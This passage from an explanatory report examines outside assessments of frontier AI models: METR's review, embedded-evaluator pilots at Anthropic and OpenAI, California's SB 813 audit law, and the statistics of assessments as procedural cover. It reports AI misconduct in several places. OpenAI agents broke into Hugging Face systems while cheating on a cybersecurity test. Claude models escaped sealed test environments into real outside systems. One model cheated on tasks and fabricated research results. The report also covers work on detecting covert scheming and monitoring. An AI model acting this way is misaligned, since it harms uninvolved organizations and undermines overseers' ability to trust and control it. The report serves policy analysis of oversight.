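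OpenAI gave Sol to selected partners on June 26, the same day METR published its summary. The company had approved the text beforehand, so it could have acted on the findings, but METR's conclusions gave it little reason to wait. OpenAI also acknowledged in its system card that the model had cheated on tasks and made up research results. There is no public evidence that METR's report delayed or changed the launch.

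A banker who could not value a company would be unlikely to publish a letter explaining why. METR published something close to such a letter, even though its client had to approve the text. This one example cannot show how often developers use their right of approval to remove findings, because the removed passages stay private, as do bankers' refusals to give an opinion.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

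In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behavior and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

The investigators had very little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first allowed the three of them, two from METR and one from Redwood, two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days of work.

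The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. He also said researchers lack good ways to understand what groups of AI agents are doing and why.

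Mother Jones concluded that the study was incomplete. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but the most damaging details come from the investigators themselves. The study's findings may still be right, and an outside account of the breach is more useful than the company's account alone. But the investigators could have missed something important, so if they don't mention a problem, that is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

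This investigation examined a failure that had already happened, not a model awaiting release. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. To catch a similar problem in time, an assessor would have needed access to the agents while OpenAI was still training or testing them.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, in which its Claude models got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity test environments and entered the real systems of outside organizations. METR was also investigating those incidents in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can therefore harm people who have nothing to do with the test, so an assessor who asks to see how a company runs its tests is also asking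 about a source of risk.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access, so they can follow a model's training and talk to the people responsible for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day.

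On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord calls on companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator," as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

That wording requires much less than employee-like access. A company could plausibly satisfy the accord with a narrow test of one model by an assessor it chose itself. CNBC reported that the pledges and the accord did not specify how the companies would fund outside assessors, how much access they would give them, or how the assessors would report.

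In the difficult negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The fear has some basis, since the details of how a company trains a model may be both valuable to a rival and necessary for judging the risk. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open.

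In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. But an embedded evaluator learns a lot from talking with staff, and employees may say less if they think those conversations could get them fired.

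### Anthropic's three levels of access

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its underlying network).

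Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the previous year. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them in public as long as it does not reveal what it had to leave out. OpenAI had much stronger rights over the report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the whole report needed its approval.

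METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. An evaluator at the lowest level carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator at the middle level gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may publicly dispute. The highest level adds employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. That may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means SecureBio is hoping for better terms from Anthropic while writing about Anthropic's work.

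Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. This arrangement looks more like those behind fairness opinions and the Brumadinho certificate, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

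Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, and should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture is large, so the fee for this work is probably a small part of its revenue, and it could afford to lose the contract. Its joint business with Anthropic is a more serious concern, because a harsh report could put much more than one fee at risk. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting. It has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money.

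### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the pilot assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord. That week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

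The four assessors are examining different things:

- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior, meaning conduct that goes against what the developer intended, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR may also test the company's monitoring in a second assessment, on which the two had reached a preliminary agreement.
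- **Apollo Research** will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **Transluce** will review the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior.
- **Goodfire** will analyze models during training and help OpenAI fix unwanted behavior.

This is a change from a short test of a finished model. The assessors will examine training and internal use, where Apollo had said some of the most serious risks arise. OpenAI says they will get some of the same material as its own researchers, including source code, training data and partly trained versions of models.

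The access is still much narrower than an employee's. The next table compares the published terms of two of the pilots with those Anthropic gave METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the assessor can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, with some exclusions | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past test records and safety documents |
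| Conversations with staff | METR sought private interviews; the final terms are unclear | With employees whom OpenAI has authorized | Unclear |
| The company's control over publication | Narrow redactions, but no veto over findings | Redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Redactions of non-public information, and no publication of results on internal-only models |

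Apollo works under several of these limits. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI decides who is approved. If an employee not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

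Apollo also cannot freely publish what employees tell it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a week. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and mistakes, but it makes conversations less useful as evidence of anything the company does not want to confirm.

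Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement. Goldman's letter to Twitter's board also listed what the bank had not checked. But a banker's list of exclusions mainly protects the banker, while Apollo's could pressure OpenAI by showing which information the company refused to provide.

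Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desk space. OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

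Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results on such models, even if the most worrying behavior appears there. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can also take a dispute to that committee. The directors who oversee safety therefore could not easily claim later that nobody had told them what Transluce found.

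METR's assessment for OpenAI is also narrower than METR wanted. In a proposal for such assessments published in October, METR wrote that outsiders would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the pilot would be "less expansive" than the proposal. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run and access that OpenAI has agreed to.

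Goodfire's work looks the least like an independent audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve their models, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that recently discussed a sale to OpenAI is an odd choice if the aim is to convince outsiders.

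### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's critics generally accept that the four assessors are competent but object to the terms they work under. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell an assessor what it has missed. Her comments appear in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' repost of a report by the US broadcaster NPR.

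OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These are fair points about a first attempt, but Altman had promised employee-like access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions the White House accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He thinks the pilots may well satisfy the accord but do not satisfy the pledge, and he hopes OpenAI will treat them as a step toward fuller access. He also gives the company credit for inviting credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to.

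Apollo is taking part in the pilot but has become one of its critics. It had called the pilot an ambitious first step but said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. In that case, Apollo could still publish a useful report, but it would mostly describe what Apollo had been unable to check.

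OpenAI's pilots fall somewhere between the first two of Brundage and colleagues' levels. They move toward level 2 by giving assessors more private information than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. But level 2 also requires assessors to look at risks across the company, and each pilot covers a limited set of models, records or claims. METR's arrangement with Anthropic appears closer to level 2 because it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models, but neither it nor the pilots come near level 4, the highest.

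It is also unclear how much a bad finding would affect a developer's decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing frontier models. The announced terms deal mainly with what assessors may see and publish, and much less with what a developer must do if an assessor finds a serious problem. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled its terms.

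## What legal protection does an outside AI assessment buy?

In California, an outside assessment gives an AI developer evidence to use in court, but it does not block a lawsuit. The 2025 version of a state bill, SB 813, would have let developers defeat most injury claims by showing that a private body had certified their model. Under the version that became law in September 2026, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

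### How California's liability shield shrank

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 on February 21, 2025, and amended it on March 26, according to the bill record in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Under the March text, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defense. The defendant would have to prove only that the certificate was in force at the time of the injury, not that it had been careful. The defense would exclude only claims of intentional misconduct.

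The Senate's judiciary committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, after McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. Under the new text, dated May 1, a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the injured person could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption protected only the model's developer, while the March defense had covered companies and individuals who used a certified model.

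The bill then stalled in the appropriations committee on May 23. McNerney brought it back on January 5, 2026, in a version that would create a state commission to designate the private assessors, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes no liability protection in that version. The analysis's cost estimate still mentions the presumption, but that passage repeats the 2025 estimate almost word for word.

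The Assembly's privacy committee added the milder clause about lawsuits in July. Legislators later dropped the commission and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency. Both houses passed the final text on August 30, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. An essay by the Institute for Law & AI says that SB 813 failed, but only its liability shield did.

| Version | Effect of an assessment in a lawsuit |
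|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Certification defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, until contrary evidence appears |
| January 5, 2026 | No special effect |
| July 2, 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 9, 2026 (signed) | The same |

### One accident under three versions

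Suppose a certified AI system drives a delivery van that kills a cyclist. The developer's records show that the system often missed cyclists at dusk and that managers released it anyway.

Under the March 2025 text, the family would lose unless it could show intentional misconduct. Ignoring a known danger is reckless, but a court might well decide that it was not intentional misconduct. The delivery company could have used the same certificate in its defense, even if its drivers had reported the problem.

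Under the May 2025 text, the family would put the developer's records in evidence, and the presumption would probably no longer apply. The case would continue much like any other negligence case. Under the signed law, the court makes no presumption, and a jury would weigh the audit against the records.

The May version would therefore have given developers less protection than it appeared to. A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so a presumption of care that contrary evidence can rebut changes little. It would have helped mainly against a plaintiff with little evidence, whose case the developer might have ended before trial. This can matter in AI cases, since much of the evidence about how a company tested a model is in the company's own files.

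What the signed clause adds is less clear. A court could probably have considered an outside audit without it. When the Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, opposed the shield in 2025, they argued that a company could already tell a court it had followed a certifier's standards, and that the court could then decide whether the standards were any good. The law that passed is close to their description of existing law.

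A legal commentary published by Mondaq calls the clause's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, which may give developers "some protection." That seems fair if the audit went well. But the clause refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed" and does not say that the company must have passed. If an auditor had warned the van's developer about cyclists, the family could use the same clause to argue that the audit was relevant.

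The clause also covers only an audit performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter," according to the copy of the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Until the state identifies such standards, no audit can qualify, and METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, would be ordinary evidence. But the clause does not say that an IVO must perform the audit, so a developer may be able to get the same legal benefit from an assessor without that designation.

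### Why some people wanted a shield

The main argument for the shield was that few developers would volunteer to open their records to a demanding assessor, and risk an unfavorable report, without a reward. Protection from lawsuits is valuable to a company and costs the state little up front. In return, the state could ask for more care than the law already requires. The March 2025 text used the term "heightened care" for this without defining it.

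Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed an exchange of this kind in 2025. Private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and certification would protect those developers from injury claims over their customers' misuse of a model. McNerney's March text was broader because it would also have protected developers from the results of their own carelessness. The difference matters because a developer has much more control over its own testing than over what a criminal does with its product.

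Fathom, a group that wanted to become a certifier, sponsored the bill. It argued that private experts could update their standards faster than legislators can amend a statute, and it compared the proposed bodies to those that write accounting standards and rate green buildings. A group of academics and civil society experts also supported the bill, saying that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that companies would benefit from clearer rules.

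These are good arguments for letting private experts write safety standards. They are weaker arguments for the shield, because standards can be useful without a rule that excuses careless companies that have a certificate. The case for the shield depends on whether companies would accept verification without it. Because California's final law offers so little protection, the number of developers who volunteer there will help answer that question.

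### Why the shield lost

The most detailed criticism came from the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), they called the March version of the bill "near total immunity" for injuries and property damage. The staff wrote that liability compensates victims and gives companies a reason to prevent harm. A certified developer would have little financial reason to look for dangers that the certifier had missed.

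The staff thought the shield could even discourage a company from investigating suspected faults in a certified model it uses. The company would lose its protection only for intentional misconduct, but if it investigated a fault and kept using the model, its findings might help prove intent. Fairness opinions raise a similar problem, because directors cannot rely in good faith on a letter they know to be wrong.

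A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute found another gap. The defense depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened. It would still apply if the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate, or if the attorney general had begun to remove the certifier, however long the process took.

The certifiers' incentives were also a problem. They would compete for developers' business, which the staff said could start "a race to the bottom." The worst penalty they faced under the bill was losing their designation. Because a certificate would bring legal protection, a developer would want one even from a certifier nobody trusted, much as bond issuers wanted AAA ratings to satisfy their buyers' regulators.

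Fathom's own position made these worries more concrete. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise to qualify and that it was one of them. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one applicant. Certifiers were supposed to be independent of the AI industry, but each would have audited its own independence and reported the result.

A sponsor that hopes to issue certificates has an obvious reason to make them valuable. Fathom's interest does not show that its arguments were wrong, however, since the people who know most about assessments often sell or perform them. The Consumer Attorneys had an interest on the other side, because a liability shield would have left their members with fewer cases.

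### Why the software industry objected too

The bill would have shielded technology companies, but their trade associations opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce said that phrases such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague, and that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers. TechNet, which represents technology companies, preferred to build on existing international and American standards bodies. Both associations worried that requiring certifiers to be independent of industry would exclude people who knew how the systems worked.

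TechNet still opposed SB 813 after the bill lost its liability protection. In January 2026 it complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives" for companies to take part. By July it was warning that companies might have to satisfy several incompatible sets of best practices, since Ohio was considering its own IVO proposal and Connecticut a pilot program.

In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Chamber asked whether the new standards would be advice or would work as unofficial regulation. Even under a purely voluntary law, a state-backed standard can influence a lawsuit, because a plaintiff can show it to a jury as a description of what careful developers do and point out that the defendant did less.

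The signed law partly addresses this concern by providing that failure to comply with a standard does not by itself establish liability, though a plaintiff can presumably still use the failure along with other evidence. The industry also won a place in the process, because the working groups that help identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge should make the standards more practical, but their presence also gives developers some influence over the standards that courts may later use to judge them.

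### What California requires of AI auditors

SB 813 does not require anyone to get an audit. AB 1405, a companion law signed the same day, regulates AI auditors. Industry groups had objected to earlier proposals because no established profession of AI auditors existed, and the two laws address that objection. By July 2026, no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in California, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For example, legislators had removed a yearly outside audit from SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

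Under AB 1405, nobody in California may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" after January 1, 2029, without registering with the state. These are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would not obviously count unless a state law called for it.

Mondaq lists the main conditions for registered auditors:

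- They may not take an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- They may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.
- Their reports must cover the scope, results, limits and remedies for any deficiencies, and say whether the client followed its own safety standards.
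- They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

Rules like the first two would probably have disqualified TÜV SÜD from certifying the Brumadinho dam. Under the ten-year rule, a person who sues several years after an audit may still be able to obtain the working papers and see what the auditor left out of its conclusions.

Under SB 813, the assessed company may pay an IVO reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. This is stricter than FINRA's rule for fairness opinions, which only requires banks to disclose contingent fees.

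The ban does not stop a company from choosing an assessor it expects to be lenient, or from rewarding a favorable report with more work. The law addresses these pressures more generally. When the state designates IVOs, it must consider whether their financial relationships affect their judgment and whether they are free of the client's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

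SB 813 requires IVOs to send the state a summary of their methods each year and describe changes in their funding and governance, but it does not require them to publish what they found about a particular company. Injured people might therefore learn of a bad audit only after they sue.

### The September order and the November recommendations

Within ten days of signing the two laws, Newsom decided they were moving too slowly. The breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had alarmed the public. On September 18, he ordered the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months ahead of the statutory deadline. The agency must also open the auditor registry by December 1, 2027.

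The order asked for recommendations by November 16 on whether the largest developers should have to accept auditors inside their offices and have outsiders verify their safety frameworks. Newsom published the response on November 18. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes an 85-page plan meant partly to ensure that audits are accurate and not "regulatory theater."

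The expert panel behind the plan wants to replace voluntary assessment with a legal duty. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the law required assessment, the state would no longer need to reward developers for it with protection from lawsuits, and that need was the main argument for the 2025 shield.

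CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports two further proposals about assessors. The state would license IVOs and could revoke the license of one that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to evaluations instead of letting companies choose their own. In October, METR's Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working together. A ban on result-dependent fees doesn't address that pressure, but state assignment could reduce it. Random assignment was also part of the reform that cut false pollution reports in Gujarat.

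None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quoted does not mention audits. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing discussion of independent evaluation but did not endorse its specific proposals.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in the same week, shows how little some assessments might help a defendant. The state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. Even a thorough test of a finished model would not rebut that charge, because the alleged carelessness occurred during development and testing. An audit of the company's testing procedures would be more relevant, but it could help either the state or OpenAI.

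### Illinois, Washington and Brussels

Illinois has chosen to require audits. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The governor had said he would sign the bill, and he apparently had by September, when Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) counted Illinois among the states with laws similar to SB 53.

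SB 315 applies to companies that develop large foundation models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must describe any significant departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency officials can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

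A developer in Illinois therefore cannot avoid an unfavorable report by declining to commission one, although it still picks the auditor. The report can become evidence against the company. If an auditor finds in March that a developer skipped a required test, and the model causes harm in June, the developer will have trouble claiming it did not know. The support from OpenAI and Anthropic weakens the claim that large developers will accept outside audits only in exchange for a liability shield. However, the two companies may have preferred one state's audit rule to something stricter elsewhere.

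In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal center would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would hire one to check their compliance and assess whether their safety measures were adequate. The assessment of adequacy goes beyond the Illinois audit, in which a company with a weak framework could still get a good report. The center would review the results and could refer problems to the US attorney general.

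Anthropic proposed its own framework that month. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including any disagreement with its main claims. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on a single developer. The framework sets a higher standard than Anthropic's later arrangement with Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly.

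| | Who must be assessed | Who hires and pays the assessor | Who sees the report | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California law) | Nobody | The client, but an IVO's pay may not depend on the result | The client; SB 813 does not require publication | Relevant, not conclusive |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers of large models with over $500 million in revenue, every year | The developer | State officials; the public gets a summary | Probably ordinary evidence |
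| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Large frontier developers, twice a year | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | The federal center, which would publish combined findings | Possible referral for enforcement |

The European Union relies on a voluntary code of practice. The version published in July 2025 commits developers who sign it to having qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception accounts for the shortage of assessors, but it weakens the commitment most where outside expertise is scarcest. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act. European regulators thus gave the code about the same legal weight that California's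 SB 813 later gave an audit, although SB 813 concerns lawsuits by people who say they were harmed rather than compliance with a regulation.

### How hiring rules weigh a test

California already had a more informative way to treat testing in court. Its employment regulations have covered automated hiring tools since October 2025. If an applicant claims that such a tool discriminated, the employer can point to tests for bias, but the regulations also direct attention to what those tests were worth. Connecticut's hiring rules use similar factors:

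- **Quality.** A test that compares realistic applications counts for more than a few examples supplied by the tool's seller.
- **Recency.** A test from two years ago may say little about software that the seller has updated since.
- **Scope.** A check for sex discrimination does not show that the tool treats older applicants fairly.
- **Results.** A test that found a large gap between groups can help the applicant instead of the employer.
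- **Response.** An employer that found a problem and fixed it is in a better position than one that filed the report away.

In California the absence of bias testing is also relevant, so an employer cannot assume that it will be safer in court if it never tests.

The same factors would separate AI developers that SB 813 treats alike. Suppose one developer has a clean audit of a model's earlier version, completed nine months before release. Another has a month-old audit of the released version. That audit found that users could get around the model's safeguards against hacking, so the developer delayed the release, repaired the safeguards and had the auditor test them again. Under SB 813, each developer can tell the court that it was audited, and the law doesn't specify which audit deserves more weight. Under the hiring factors, the second developer has much better evidence of care, even though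 its first report was worse.

A sensible judge could reach the same conclusion under SB 813, because the word "relevant" lets the judge consider an audit's quality. But different judges may give similar audits very different weight, so a developer deciding whether to pay for a demanding assessment cannot know in advance how much it will help. The hiring factors do not remove that uncertainty, but a company can at least see from them that a recent and thorough test, followed by repairs, should count for more than a cheap one that found nothing.

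They also reduce the temptation to avoid bad news. Under SB 813, a developer that fears an embarrassing report can skip the audit with no consequence under the bill itself, though a plaintiff may still argue that a careful company would have commissioned one.

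## Which features turn an assessment into cover, and do AI assessments have them?

We learn little from an approval if the assessor would have approved almost anything. To judge a favorable report, we need to know how often the assessor approves unsafe models, how often it rejects safe ones, and whether the developer asked other assessors first.

### What a pass tells us

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for assessment, and 100 of them are unsafe. Every assessor passes 99 percent of the safe models, or 891 of 900. A lenient assessor also passes 90 of the 100 unsafe ones, so 90 of its 981 passes, or 9.2 percent, go to unsafe models. A pass from this assessor therefore barely lowers the probability that a model is unsafe, which was 10 percent before the assessment.

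A stricter assessor passes only 30 of the unsafe models. It passes 921 models in total, so the chance that a passed model is unsafe is 30 / 921, or 3.3 percent.

Suppose each developer tries three of the stricter assessors and publishes one favorable report. If the assessors' errors are independent, an unsafe model has a 34.3 percent chance (0.7³) of failing all three. The other 65.7 percent of unsafe models get at least one pass, as does practically every safe model.

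| How the developer gets its pass | Safe models that pass (of 900) | Unsafe models that pass (of 100) | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lenient assessor | 891 | 90 | 9.2% |
| One stricter assessor | 891 | 30 | 3.3% |
| At least one of three stricter assessors | about 900 | about 66 | 6.8% |

A reader who sees only the published report would put the risk at 3.3 percent, about half its true level. If the developer had to publish all three reports and all were favorable, the risk would be about 0.3 percent. These figures assume that assessors err independently, but assessors who use the same tests tend to miss the same dangers. If their errors were identical, the risk after a pass would stay at 3.3 percent however many assessors the developer tried.

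Even the lenient assessor is of some use. It fails only 19 models, but 10 of them are unsafe, so a model that fails has about a 53 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with 10 percent for models overall. Defenders of fairness opinions similarly say that the letters are valuable because of the deals that bankers quietly stop. But if developers release the failed models anyway, all 100 unsafe models reach the public, whichever assessor they hired.

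The percentages in the example are assumptions, because nobody knows the real error rates of AI assessments. To measure them, researchers would need models already known to be safe or unsafe, and the field has no agreed line between the two. Brundage and colleagues write that organizations differ substantially on what counts as a dangerous capability or an acceptable risk, and often don't state the criteria for passing.

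### Five tests for cover

An opinion obtained as procedural cover would not have changed the client's decision. For an unfavorable opinion to change a decision, the assessor must be free to object, and the client must not be able to replace it with a friendlier one. The objection must concern the decision at hand and arrive while the decision is still open, and someone must act on it. That suggests five questions to ask about any assessment:

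1. Could the answer have been no?
2. Who chose the assessor?
3. Did the scope match the decision?
4. Did the report come in time?
5. Did anyone act on it?

Failure of any one of the five conditions can stop a warning from changing the decision. If each condition held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of justified warnings would change the decision (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A report that fails a condition is weaker evidence that the client took care, but the failure does not prove that the client wanted cover, since a board may sincerely want advice and get it too late.

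**Could the answer have been no?** A bank can refuse to call a price fair, but it rarely has to, because it can defend a wide range of prices. An AI assessor has similar latitude when a developer's claims are vague. If a company says only that its safeguards are "robust," no test result clearly contradicts it. If it says that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks succeed, an assessor whose attacks succeed 50 times in 1,000 has refuted the claim. Brundage and colleagues write that developers often make vague claims about their safeguards and set very high levels for unacceptable risk in their safety frameworks. An assessor who checks only whether a model reaches such a threshold will find nothing to object to if no current model could reach it.

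In both fields, the client usually chooses the assessor. It is also hard to tell whether an AI developer shopped around, because the documents it publishes about a model sometimes do not name the assessors. One remedy is to require several approvals. A 1977 charter amendment at Brunswick Corporation required two independent banks to find certain transactions fair. Bebchuk and Kahan doubted that extra opinions would tell shareholders much, because banks' estimates vary so widely, and noted that shareholders would have to pay for them. The numerical example supports their doubts if the assessors are lenient, since two independent passes would still leave the risk at 8.4 percent.

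**Did the scope match the decision?** A board decides whether to sell the company, while its bank judges only the price. The gap is often wider for AI. A developer that releases a model accepts all of its risks, but outside assessments that use private information mostly cover biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking risks, along with deception. They also usually examine single uses of a model, but an attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks and spread them across several accounts. Testing the model alone would not show whether the developer could detect this. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor judges a whole system by only one of its parts.

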